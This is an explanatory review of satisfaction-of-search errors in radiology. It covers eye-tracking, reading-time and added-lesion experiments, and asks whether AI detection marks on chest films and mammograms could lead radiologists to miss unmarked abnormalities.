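# Satisfaction of search in radiology and whether AI marks have the same effect

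## How radiologists search an image and what an AI mark adds

Satisfaction of search is a drop in the detection of one abnormality on a medical image when the same examination contains another, or when the reader has already found one. For example, a radiologist who finds a spot in the lung is more likely to miss a broken rib on the same film than if the rib were the only abnormality. The name dates from the 1960s, when radiologists supposed that a first find satisfied the reader and so ended the search. It has stuck, although researchers still argue over the cause. Psychologists, who reproduce the effect with letters on a screen, call it a subsequent search miss. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of both fields, reports that such misses make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

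Software can now outline suspicious places on an image before the radiologist has looked at it. If an outlined spot affects radiologists the same way as a lesion they found themselves, the software could help with the lesion it marks but make them more likely to miss one it leaves unmarked.

### A glance, then a search

A chest radiograph is a flat X-ray image in which the ribs, heart, blood vessels and lungs overlap. A mammogram is a similar image of the breast. The overlap makes both hard to read. For example, a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, can look much like a blood vessel or the end of a rib.

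Experienced radiologists can learn a lot from a medical image before their eyes move. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest films for a fifth of a second to radiologists, who still classified about 70% of them correctly, compared with nearly all of them when they had unlimited time. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes this experiment and a later one by Evans and colleagues using mammograms. In the later study, radiologists who saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second could tell abnormal from normal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality better than chance.

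The first impression can be a sense that something is wrong without a sense of where, but it often includes a location. In the gaze recordings used in *Using gaze tracking data and mixture distribution analysis*, about 57% of the cancers on mammograms had a 95% chance of drawing the reader's gaze within the first second, while the rest took anywhere from 1 to 15 seconds. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes the oldest account of this, the global-focal model, in which the expert compares the whole image with a stored idea of what normal and abnormal images look like, then looks at whatever deviates. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that the quick impression works for whole chest films, but works less well when the film is upside down and plays little part in judging an isolated piece of the film such as a nodule.

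After the glance, the eyes alternate between fixations, which are pauses of roughly a tenth of a second or more, and saccades, the quick jumps between them (as defined by Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). People make about four saccades a second. They see fine detail only close to the point of gaze, and how far from that point they can detect something depends on what it is. Kundel's group measured a useful radius of 3.5 degrees for faint lung nodules. At 63 cm, the viewing distance in one of the group's experiments, that is a circle roughly 8 cm wide on a film of 35 by 43 cm.

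No radiologist covers the whole film with sharp vision. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, cite eye-movement recordings in which radiologists left large parts of the lungs outside their sharp vision but said they had scanned the film adequately. People are poor at judging where they have looked. In a test with ordinary scenes that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers who clicked on the places they thought they had looked at did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

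Experts look at less of the image than beginners do because they have learned where lesions don't occur, so their patchy coverage isn't carelessness. When the Philadelphia group forced fuller coverage by showing chest films in six pieces, radiologists found no more nodules and made 37% more false reports. Nodine and Mello-Thoms report in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* that mammographers found 71% of the true lesions within 25 seconds, and that searching longer turned up few new lesions and raised the risk of error. A reader who stops soon after finding an abnormality may be following a habit that usually works well.

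### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the gaze of clinicians searching chest films for nodules, and sorted the misses by whether and how long the reader had looked at the lesion. About 30% were search errors, in which the reader's gaze never landed on the lesion. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the reader looked at it too briefly to recognise anything. About 45% were decision errors, in which the reader looked for long enough but still did not report the lesion, perhaps having taken it for a vessel or an old scar. Most of the missed nodules had therefore been within the reader's useful field of view.

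To apply the scheme, a researcher draws a circle around each missed lesion and compares how long the gaze rested inside it (the dwell time) with a fixed cut-off. Brunyé and colleagues give the 1978 rule as 0.6 seconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, puts the cut-off at 0.48 seconds, and Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts it at about half a second. The size of the circle also matters, because a wider one turns some search errors into errors of the other kinds.

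These discrepancies probably matter less than the use of a single cut-off for every abnormality. The scoping review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* describes a study in which readers looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second, which makes those misses decision errors under any of the cut-offs just given. Adamo and colleagues object that different abnormalities need different dwell times, so a single cut-off will misclassify some misses.

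The 1981 experiment by Carmody and colleagues suggests how this happens. Four radiologists searched chest images, some with a single nodule and some normal. The researchers counted comparative scans, in which a radiologist looked at the nodule, jumped at least 5 degrees to another part of the film, and returned. The radiologists made such scans 19% of the time for nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% for those they reported with low confidence, and 86% for those they looked at but did not report. The researchers took the last figure as a sign that readers had noticed something and decided against reporting it, which may well be right. But it also means that dwell time accumulates on faint lesions, because readers keep returning to compare them with normal anatomy. Six hundred milliseconds may therefore be plenty of time to assess an obvious nodule but too little for a faint one.

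The mix of errors also varies with the lesion and the reader. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reviews gaze studies of breast tomosynthesis, a technique that produces a stack of X-ray slices. Missed microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, were split about equally between search and recognition errors, while missed larger masses were mostly recognition errors. In the mammogram study by Nodine and Mello-Thoms, a dwell of one second was associated with true detections for mammographers but not for trainees. Hu, Kundel and colleagues (1994), in *Searching for bone fractures*, found that readers looked longer at fractures they missed than at normal bone they correctly left unreported, so a long look at an unreported spot carries information, though it doesn't by itself show what the reader was thinking.

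### Accuracy and the decision threshold

Researchers judge a reader by false reports as well as misses, since someone who reported every shadow would miss nothing. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader reports as abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader reports as normal. Both depend on the reader's decision threshold, the amount of evidence the reader wants before reporting an abnormality.

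The invented counts below are for 100 films with a fracture and 100 without.

| Reader | Fractures reported (of 100) | False reports (of 100) | Sensitivity | Specificity | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Same eye, stricter threshold | 60 | 8 | 60% | 92% | 0.88 |
| Poorer eye | 60 | 20 | 60% | 80% | 0.78 |

With either change, the reader misses 20 more fractures. The stricter reader can tell fractured from intact bone as well as before but needs more evidence to report a fracture, and so also makes fewer false reports. The reader with the poorer eye is less able to tell the two apart and doesn't make fewer false reports.

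ROC area (from "receiver operating characteristic", a term of signal detection) separates these cases. Readers rate how confident they are that each film is abnormal. The researcher moves a cut-off through the ratings and at each step plots sensitivity against the rate of false reports. The area under the resulting curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal film gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A pure change of threshold moves the reader along the curve and leaves the area as it was. (The areas in the table assume that the evidence from normal and abnormal films follows two bell curves of equal width.)

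The same reasoning applies to readers with AI help. The systematic review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* lists a study by Dorr and colleagues in which sensitivity rose from 47% to 61% with AI while specificity fell from 79% to 75%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a looser threshold alone would have raised sensitivity to only about 52%, so most of the gain looks like better discrimination, which the sensitivity figures alone could not have shown.

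### What the software puts on the image

An AI mark is a symbol or outline that software places on a region it rates as suspicious. Papers from the 2000s call the software computer-aided detection, or CAD, and the mark a prompt. An unmarked lesion is a real lesion that the software did not mark, either because it missed it or because it was not built to find that kind of lesion.

When the software is used as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the image unaided, then displays the marks and looks again. *Effect of CAD on radiologists detection of lung nodules* says several early systems were approved for this use in mammography and lung imaging. If radiologists keep everything they found on the unaided pass, the marks can only add to their findings. When the software is used as a concurrent reader, the marks are visible from the start and can influence where the radiologist looks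 from the first fixation. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says that companies have validated most commercial algorithms for one of these two uses. A third arrangement, in which the software reads first and the radiologist checks only its results, was not licensed for clinical use when the guide was published.

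Concurrent reading is attractive because it is quicker. The guide cites several studies in which it took less time than second reading but performance was slightly poorer.

Current systems differ from older ones in how engineers build them and what they display. Older programs typically combined hand-designed image measurements with a conventional classifier. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* lists one such system for lung nodules on CT scans, trained on 330 datasets. Newer programs use deep learning, in which a neural network learns useful features from example images.

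The display has also changed, and some systems now score the findings they mark. *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography* (Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues, 2011) describes traditional CAD as showing the most suspicious locations without indicating how suspicious each one was. Such a mark can prevent a search error by drawing the eye to a spot, but it helps little with a decision error, where the reader has seen the spot and is unsure of it. The study compared traditional CAD with a version that showed the computer's score for a location on request. Six readers, none of them radiologists, read 223 chest films and did better with the scores when few false reports were allowed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a current breast system that gives a score for the whole examination as well as a location and score for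 each finding.

Marks from older systems were also often wrong. *Computer aided detection proves useful*, an undated trade report from Diagnostic Imaging, gives an average of 4.5 false marks per chest radiograph for one early system. Readers who have to dismiss four or five marks on every film have good reason to take marks lightly, and may give more weight to an unmarked area than to a mark. A program that made few marks and was usually right would put readers in a different position, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from old CAD to new AI.

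### A marked nodule and an unmarked fracture

Taylor shows a chest film of a two-week-old premature baby, taken to check the position of a feeding tube. The tube was correctly placed, but the radiologist missed a healing fracture of the left upper arm at the edge of the picture. No software was involved, and the tube was the purpose of the examination rather than an abnormality, but the case shows how easily a radiologist checking one part of a film can miss a visible fracture in another.

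Suppose an adult's chest film shows a nodule in the right lung and a fractured rib on the left. The software outlines the nodule but doesn't mark the rib, and the radiologist reports the nodule and misses the fracture. Would the radiologist have caught the fracture without the outline?

If the outline caused the miss, it may have acted as a first find. The radiologist would then treat the outlined nodule much as if he or she had found it unaided, and the search for anything else would suffer as it does after an ordinary find. Alternatively, the radiologist may have taken the unmarked rib to be normal, assuming the software would have marked any fracture. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including its lack of output. Unlike the effect of a first find, it could happen on a film with no marks.

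A radiologist can reasonably take an unmarked rib as an all-clear only if they believe the software looks for fractures. If it marks only nodules, the lack of a mark on a rib carries no information about fractures. The outlined nodule could still act as a first find. When the marks appear also matters. A radiologist who saw the fracture on an unaided first reading has already listed it by the time the marks are shown, whereas with concurrent marks, the outline is already visible before the radiologist looks at the rib.

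Much of the testing of AI help doesn't measure whether radiologists miss findings the software doesn't mark, such as a rib fracture. The thoracic imaging guide notes that studies comparing concurrent with second reading often measured performance on only one task. Such a study can show that radiologists find more nodules when software marks them, but not whether they miss more fractures.

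## The early-stopping idea and the first controlled experiments

To find out whether a marked nodule makes radiologists miss a fracture, a researcher has to compare readings of the same fracture with and without the mark. Testing the effect of a nodule that radiologists find unaided requires comparing readings of the fracture with and without the nodule. Radiologists had talked about satisfied search for nearly thirty years before anyone ran that comparison.

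Adamo and colleagues trace the idea to a 1962 paper by the radiologist William Tuddenham on visual search and reader error, and to M. J. Smith's 1967 book *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*, which they credit with naming it. Both writers supposed that finding one abnormality leaves radiologists satisfied with their interpretation of the image, so they stop looking too early. Smith probably wrote little about it, since the handbook chapter *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018) cites only one page of the book.

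Neither writer had tested the idea, but radiologists did have good evidence that they missed a lot. Garland, a radiologist who studied reading errors, had found that experienced colleagues missed 30% of the chest films that showed disease and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Early stopping was a natural guess about the cause of some of those misses, because a missed lesion often looks obvious once someone points it out, and the simplest explanation is that the reader never looked there.

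Tuddenham therefore wanted radiologists to go over a film in a fixed order, for example from left to right, and suggested training them with an automatic scanning device. A fixed order should help a reader who skips part of the film, but it would do little for one who looks straight at a lesion and fails to recognise it.

The satisfaction could also have more to do with diagnosis than with looking. Taylor describes a first abnormality that "satisfies the search for meaning". *Satisfaction of search*, an entry in the online reference work Radiopaedia, uses the same phrase and likens the error to premature closure, emergency physicians' term for settling on a diagnosis too soon. A radiologist who has found the cause of a patient's cough might keep looking at the film but with less interest in what else is there. If so, a finding that explains the symptoms should lead to more missed abnormalities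 than an incidental one.

Some writers now define satisfaction of search by its proposed explanation, early stopping. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of missed cancers on mammograms, describes it in a table as "premature termination after the first finding", though the main text refers more cautiously to reduced vigilance. Radiopaedia also defines the error as a failure to go on searching, then says that early halting is only one of many theories about it. Defining the error this way assumes that early stopping causes it, which is what the experiments were meant to test.

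### The added-nodule experiment

Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa, which included radiologists and psychologists, ran the first laboratory study, *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990). They started with radiographs that contained native lesions, meaning real abnormalities that the patients had. They made a second version of each image by adding a simulated nodule (the added abnormality) that didn't overlap the native lesion (the test abnormality). To compare readers' accuracy on the two versions, they scored only responses to the native lesion.

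An ROC curve also needs images without a native lesion, where any report of something other than the nodule is a false positive. In a later experiment by the same group, *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues used 58 chest radiographs, half with native abnormalities of various kinds. Twenty readers viewed each film twice, once with an added nodule and once without.

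The Iowa experiment used the same patient, film and native lesion in both conditions, which rules out several other explanations for a missed second lesion. Patients with two abnormalities may be sicker than patients with one, their films may be more cluttered, and their second abnormality may be fainter than a typical lone abnormality. The nodule also couldn't hide the native lesion, since the two didn't overlap. The simulated nodules may sometimes have had steeper edges than real ones, making them easier to find. This doesn't affect the comparison, because finding the nodules didn't count toward readers' scores.

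The researchers measured accuracy by the ROC area and by a measure they labelled de, which expresses how well a reader separates abnormal from normal as the distance between the two bell curves of evidence, in units of their average width. They calculated each measure first by fitting a curve to each reader's ratings and averaging the results, and then by fitting one curve to all the readers' ratings together. Accuracy was lower when the nodule was present in all four comparisons.

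| Measure | t | Reported p | p if two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area, average of readers | 2.364 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| de, average of readers | 2.648 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| ROC area, pooled ratings | 1.573 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| de, pooled ratings | 1.934 | 0.047 | 0.09 |

The last column is a recalculation. The reported p values match one-sided tests with seven degrees of freedom, which suggests that there were eight readers. A one-sided test here checks only for a fall in accuracy. This is defensible because the researchers had reason to expect a fall, but it halves the p values compared with a two-sided test.

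Berbaum and colleagues called the effect substantial, but the test results are more modest. The drop in ROC area is reasonably convincing when averaged over readers, though the drop in pooled ROC area isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level, even on a one-sided test. A drop in ROC area is still harder to explain away than a drop in the number of lesions reported, because a stricter reporting threshold alone wouldn't lower the ROC area.

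The design treats readers the same whether they notice the nodule before a native lesion, after it, or not at all. Adamo and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with the theories, which all concern how one find affects the next. The experiment shows only that adding a nodule to the film makes readers worse at detecting something else. If the harm comes only from finding the nodule first, the other readings dilute it, and the effect of a first find is larger than the measured drop.

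The effect of an AI mark's presence may be more useful to measure, because a hospital can control whether an outline appears on the image but not the order in which a radiologist notices things.

The original experiment measured only how the nodule affected detection of the native lesion. Samuel and colleagues later added films with the nodule alone, so they could also measure how the native lesion affected detection of the nodule.

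### Three explanations and what they predict

The Iowa group soon had two alternative explanations to early stopping. The perceptual set explanation is that finding a nodule biases the reader toward things that look like nodules, which makes a fracture or an enlarged heart easier to miss. The resource depletion explanation is that the first find takes up attention the reader needs for the next lesion. Psychologists later added working memory, the short-term store the reader uses to keep track of what the first lesion was and where it was.

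Early stopping gives the clearest prediction about reading time. If readers stop as soon as they find something, they should finish sooner on average when a film has two abnormalities than when it has one, because they have two chances of an early find. The other two explanations don't require readers to finish early. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Explanation | Reading time with two abnormalities | Gaze and the missed lesion | Lesions most at risk |
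|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Shorter than with one | The gaze never reaches it | Those in the parts of the film the reader leaves until last |
| Perceptual set | Much the same | The gaze passes it by, or lands on it without the reader recognising it | Those that look unlike the first |
| Resource depletion | Much the same | The gaze usually lands on it, but the reader fails to recognise it | Faint ones, ones in cluttered areas, and ones the reader meets just after the first |

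Reading time therefore offers a fairly direct test of early stopping. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991) applied this test about a year and a half after the first experiment and did not find the expected shorter reading times. Gaze is less decisive. If the reader never looked at a lesion, early stopping could be the cause, but Adamo and colleagues explain how the other two explanations could also fit. A reader tuned to nodules may not be drawn to look at a fracture at the edge of vision. A full working memory may shrink the area around the point of gaze in which the reader can take in information, so that a faint lesion there no longer prompts a look. Early stopping is harder to reconcile with a missed lesion that the reader looked at for a long time, since the search was still under way.

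The best way to separate perceptual set from resource depletion is to vary how similar the two lesions are. A reader tuned to nodules should find a second nodule easily but have trouble finding a fracture, whereas a reader short of attention should have trouble with both. The added-nodule experiments didn't allow this comparison because they paired a nodule with other kinds of abnormality. Taylor describes the native lesions in the 1990 study as nodules too, which would make it a test with similar lesions. But in the Iowa group's own later summary, *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) say that readers missed "various abnormalities" when a nodule was present.

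Adamo and colleagues describe a study of injured patients in which satisfaction of search was weaker when both fractures were minor than when one was major and the other minor. They consider this suggestive evidence for perceptual set, since a reader who has just found an obvious break may be looking for more obvious breaks. But they caution that the researchers didn't measure whether the fractures looked alike. Two minor fractures in different bones can look quite different. The result would also fit the old idea of satisfied meaning, because a major fracture explains more of the patient's condition and so might satisfy the reader more.

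Both explanations could be true. The same radiologist could stop searching early on one film and keep searching but overlook a fracture on another. The average drop in accuracy in the 1990 experiment could include both kinds of miss, and it does not show the proportion of each.

### Contrast studies and bone films

The Iowa group next studied X-ray examinations with an added contrast material, a substance that makes part of the body, such as the bowel, stand out. *Satisfaction of Search in the Detection of Plain-Film Abnormalities* (Franken, Berbaum and colleagues, 1994) examined abnormalities visible on plain abdominal films, which are taken without contrast. Readers reported these abnormalities less often in the contrast studies than on plain films. According to Adamo and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the high-contrast areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

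Contrast material isn't an abnormality, so a conspicuous feature on the image may be enough to cause the effect even if it isn't a lesion. An AI outline is also conspicuous and not a lesion, so the contrast studies are a closer parallel in this respect than the nodule experiments.

They are weaker evidence of cause, though, because a contrast study differs from a plain film in more than brightness. The radiologist usually performs it to answer a question about a particular organ, and may reasonably concentrate there. Readers might have skipped the rest of the film, or they might have seen the other abnormality and thought it unimportant. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues used gaze recordings to distinguish between these possibilities in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*.

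By studying injured patients, the group could put the two abnormalities on separate films. For *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (1994) combined radiographs from different real patients into 65 simulated ones, choosing films that looked as if they belonged to one person. Forty-six of the simulated patients had a film with a subtle fracture, the test abnormality. In one condition, none of the patient's other films showed a fracture. In the other, the researchers replaced one of those normal films with a film that did. Readers were significantly less accurate on the subtle fracture when they had reported the added one.

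The two fractures were on separate films, so neither clutter around the test fracture nor a nearby bright spot drawing the eye away can explain the drop. The effect had carried over from one image to another within the same patient. The analysis also used cases in which readers had reported the added fracture, which brings it closer to testing the effect of a first find, although readers could still have noticed the subtle test fracture first. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients (2007)* addressed order more directly. Each of its 70 simulated patients had images of three body parts, and the researchers put the added fracture in the first.

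Ashman and colleagues took a simpler approach to bone films in 2000. They used real cases with more than one finding and counted how many findings radiologists detected. Taylor reports that radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones.

The fall from 78% to 40% can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects in the matched experiments, because the first and later findings were different lesions and Ashman's group had no copies of the films with the first finding removed. If the finding counted as first tends to be the easiest to see, detection will fall from first to second even if neither finding affects the other.

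The same pattern can appear when the lesions are equally easy to see. Suppose a film has two fractures, and a reader has an independent 53% chance of detecting each. The reader will find at least one fracture on 78% of such films, and will find both on only 36% of that 78%. So if "first" means whichever fracture the reader finds first, figures close to Ashman's can arise without satisfaction of search. The radiologists in the study may still have been subject to the effect, but the gap between 78% and 40% can't be used to estimate its size. Psychologists later found a related bias in their own experiments.

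### How common such misses are in practice

A 1997 study by Anbari and West estimated that satisfaction of search accounts for as much as a third of certain reading errors. The study examined missed diagnoses on neck radiographs taken after an injury, which are a small and unusual part of radiology. Most screening mammograms show no cancer, so their readers have far fewer opportunities to miss a second abnormality after finding a first.

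Larger collections of errors give a better idea of how often radiologists miss things in general. Taylor draws on more than 477,000 reviewed cases from a children's hospital. The department found 11,346 discrepancies (2.4% of cases) between the original report and what the images or the patient's later course showed. Errors of perception make up 48% to 80% of diagnostic errors in the studies Taylor cites. Taylor calls satisfaction of search the best-known contributor to such errors but doesn't count how many of the discrepancies occurred after the radiologist had already found another abnormality.

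In 1992, Renfrew and colleagues classified 182 cases from a problem case conference. Such cases are useful for learning what kinds of mistakes radiologists make, but they are a poor guide to how often, because colleagues bring only the cases that someone has noticed and thinks worth discussing. They don't bring the ordinary films on which a radiologist found both abnormalities.

Clinical trials offer a more systematic record because, in many cancer trials, independent radiologists read each patient's scans at set intervals and apply fixed rules, known as RECIST, to decide whether the disease has progressed. Sharma, Kota and colleagues (2022) examined such readings from four trials, covering 1,655 patients and 8,036 time points, in *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging*. Once radiologists had found that the disease had progressed, they tended to leave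 additional new lesions unmarked, in what the researchers describe as a statistically significant proportion of cases.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this to satisfaction of search, treating the finding of progression as the first abnormality. They may be right, but progression is often the endpoint of a cancer trial, so once a radiologist has established it, another new lesion won't change the result. The radiologist may therefore have seen some of the unmarked lesions and not bothered to record them. The trial records support the idea that radiologists do less once they have found what they need, but they don't show that radiologists failed to see any lesions.

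A single case can't show that finding one abnormality caused a radiologist to miss another. Chotai and colleagues describe a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast, where the mammogram showed a mass that turned out to be cancer. A CT scan to see how far the cancer had spread then revealed a second mass, also cancer, in the left breast. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they found a subtle area in the left breast that they had overlooked. The mass on the right may have distracted the reader, but the reader might also have overlooked the left side if the right had been normal, and no one can repeat the original reading without the right-sided mass to find out.

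The woman had a CT scan because of the cancer in her right breast, and the scan revealed the subtle area that had been missed on the left. If that area had been her only abnormality, a radiologist who missed it would probably have reported the mammogram as normal, and she would not have had the CT scan that exposed the mistake so soon. Collections of known errors are therefore likely to overrepresent misses that occurred after the radiologist found another abnormality.

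Chance also produces many such cases. Garland's readers missed roughly 30% of abnormal chest films. If radiologists missed 30% of abnormalities regardless of what else was on the film, they would report one and miss the other on 42% of films with two abnormalities. Each of those films would look like satisfaction of search to someone reviewing it later.

Taylor gives the example of a seven-year-old boy who had hurt his elbow in a fall. The radiologist found two subtle fractures but missed that one of the bones was out of its joint. Taylor presents this as a satisfaction of search error, and the radiologist may well have stopped searching after finding the fractures, as the name implies. But we can't tell from the radiographs and the report whether that happened or whether the radiologist went on to look at the joint and took it for normal.

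## What timing and gaze recordings showed about the second miss

Timing and gaze recordings could have helped settle what happened with the boy's elbow. From 1991, researchers timed radiologists and tracked their gaze as they read images with one abnormality and with two. Most of these researchers came to doubt that early stopping explained many of the misses, although two kinds of examination gave them reason to be less sure.

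### Reading time

For *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum's group had ten readers search chest films with and without an added nodule, and recorded when each reader found each lesion and when the reading ended. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds. On average, readers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the native lesion at 25, and made false reports at 33. When the group combined these readings with those from an earlier experiment, readers were significantly less accurate on the native lesions when the nodule was present. But they spent the same time on a film whether it had two lesions, one or none.

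The films with no lesion are the hardest to reconcile with early stopping. Nothing on a normal film can satisfy readers, so they should have spent the longest on those films, but they didn't. The time readers took to find native lesions also counts against early stopping. Readers who stop early miss the lesions they would have found late, so only their quick finds count toward the average. The average time to find a native lesion should therefore have been shorter on films with a nodule, but it didn't change.

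Adamo and colleagues take the equal total times to mean that radiologists kept searching after the first find. That seems right, but they may have searched the rest of the film less well than they would have without the nodule. Suppose a reader habitually spends about 46 seconds on each chest film. Without the nodule, all of that time goes to normal anatomy and the native lesion. If the nodule is present, the reader might spend 8 seconds examining it, comparing it with nearby vessels and reporting it, which would leave 38 seconds for the rest of the film, about a sixth less than without the nodule.

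Readers may also have stopped early on some films with a nodule and searched longer on others where the nodule made them suspect more abnormalities, and these changes could cancel out in the average time. With only ten readers, a real difference of a few seconds could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers reported that interrupting the search to time it made readers less accurate. A reader who stops to record a nodule has to decide to return to the film, and may be more aware than usual of how much is left to search. The recorded times may therefore reflect a more deliberate search than radiologists make in ordinary work.

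In this paper, Berbaum's group still explained the effect partly by early stopping, which they called "strategic halting of search". They also related it to "perceptual capture", in which the nodule seizes the reader's attention. Their timings suggest why a reader might stop strategically. False reports came 8 seconds later on average than finds of native lesions, so searching longer probably raised the risk of error here, as it does with mammograms. A reader who has learned this has a reason to stop at about the same point on every film, whether or not they have found anything. Stopping for that reason would produce equal total search times and has little to do with satisfaction.

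### Brief looks under a 30-second limit

Eye tracking shows where radiologists spent their viewing time, which total time can't. Samuel, Kundel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, recorded the gaze of eight radiologists reading chest images with simulated nodules, native abnormalities or both. According to Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists had up to 30 seconds for each image.

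The effect was the reverse of the one in Iowa. Radiologists were worse at detecting nodules when the image also contained a native abnormality (p < 0.005), but adding a nodule did not make them worse at detecting native abnormalities. The results likely differed because the two laboratories used nodules and native abnormalities of different conspicuity. Samuel and colleagues concluded that satisfaction of search is an important source of error for subtle abnormalities but not for obvious ones, and that obvious abnormalities capture attention and lower vigilance. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search: evidence of premature termination in a naturalistic image inspection task* that the added nodule was the more conspicuous lesion in the 1991 Iowa experiment. So in both laboratories, the abnormality that was easier to see interfered with detection of the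 one that was harder to see. An AI outline makes whatever it surrounds easy to see, so it could make a faint nodule distracting when it otherwise would not be.

The radiologists had looked at about 90% of the lesions they missed, so only about 10% of the misses were search errors, compared with about 30% in the 1978 study of nodules. If early stopping causes misses mainly by keeping the reader's gaze from reaching a lesion, it can't account for most of these. The short time limit makes the result more striking, because hurried readers might be expected to leave more of the image unexamined.

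When a nodule was the only abnormality and radiologists missed it, they had often looked at it for a long time, which the dwell-time rule counts as a decision error. When a native abnormality was also present, they looked only briefly at the nodules they missed, so those misses count as recognition errors. Adamo and colleagues report that recognition errors rose by 20%, but don't say whether they mean 20 percentage points or a relative increase of 20%.

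A radiologist may look only briefly at a missed nodule because the search ended too soon, although the more obvious explanation is that the native abnormality made the radiologist less able to recognise it. Suppose a reader glances at a faint spot for a third of a second and moves on. The reader would normally return to it twice, as readers in the 1981 experiment by Carmody's group tended to do with doubtful nodules. If the reader spends that time on an obvious abnormality instead, or stops before the second visit, the recording will show one short look. The researcher will then classify the miss as a failure of recognition rather than a search error, because the gaze reached the nodule, even though a longer search might have prevented the miss.

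The search times from the same experiment do support early stopping. Radiologists spent less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, as Tuddenham and Smith would have predicted. Adamo and colleagues consider this difficult to interpret because the radiologists reached the 30-second limit on more than 80% of trials. Those readings all lasted the same time whatever the image contained, so the difference in average time depends on the remaining readings, fewer than one in five. Readers in the Iowa experiment typically took 46 seconds. If Samuel's group had allowed that long, the difference might have grown, since the limit cut off the longest readings, or it might have disappeared.

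The time limit also has some merit. Hollingworth and colleagues argue that radiologists work under pressure to get through a certain number of cases, which may be what brings out early stopping. On this view, the Iowa readers had time to be thorough, and an experiment without pressure would underestimate how often radiologists stop early at work. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed limit ends every reading at the same point, while a busy radiologist can hurry through one examination to spend longer on another.

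### Long looks at chest films

If a nodule reduces the attention readers give to other lesions, they should look at a missed lesion for less time than at one they detect. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tested this in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) with 20 radiologists and ten chest films, nine of which had native abnormalities. Each radiologist saw every film with and without an added nodule while the researchers recorded how long the radiologist's gaze rested on the region around the native abnormality.

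Radiologists reported fewer of the native abnormalities when the nodule was present, but they looked at them for about as long. They spent 9.4 seconds looking at native abnormalities that they missed on films with a nodule, and 9.5 seconds looking at those that they detected on films without one. When only missed abnormalities were compared, gaze times were 7.80 seconds with the nodule and 7.45 seconds without it. The 9.4 and 7.80 second figures presumably cover different sets of lesions, and the first may be for abnormalities that the same reader had detected on the film without the nodule. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that reduced gaze did not cause satisfaction of search in chest radiographs.

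This is better evidence against early stopping than the equal reading times, because it concerns the missed lesions themselves. It also applies to the hypothetical reader who had only 38 seconds left for the rest of the film. Even if looking at the nodule left that reader less time for other regions, it didn't reduce the time spent on the region the experiment was about.

The result is harder to reconcile with the brief looks that Samuel's group recorded. A dwell of 8 or 9 seconds is many times longer than the usual cut-offs for a decision error, so by the dwell-time rule nearly all of these misses would count as decision errors. The type of lesion may explain some of the difference. A lung nodule covers only a small circle, so a gaze that rests there is probably on the nodule. Some native abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart, cover so much of the film that a reader will look within their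 borders for several seconds while thinking about something else. A long dwell there is therefore weak evidence that the reader ever considered the abnormality.

Twenty radiologists is a good number for a gaze study, but the experiment included only nine abnormalities, so one or two unusual films could have had a large influence on the averages. Only one film had no native abnormality, which gave the researchers little basis for estimating false reports. They confirmed satisfaction of search from the fall in correct detections, but that fall could also have happened if the nodule made the radiologists stricter about what they reported. Stricter reporting would fit well with the long looks at abnormalities that the radiologists didn't report.

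### Gaze on missed fractures

When a patient is injured, the reader has to open another film to find the second fracture, so stopping early would be easy to detect. In *Gaze dwell times on acute trauma injuries*, Berbaum, Brandser and colleagues (2001) examined whether misses in such patients come from faulty scanning, recognition or decisions.

After seeing a film with an added fracture, readers spent somewhat less time on the patient's later films, but they generally did look at the fractures they failed to report. As with the faint nodule in a hurried reading, the lost time may still have contributed to these misses. A subtle fracture can require a second look or a comparison with a neighbouring bone, and a reader who spends less time on a film has fewer chances to do either.

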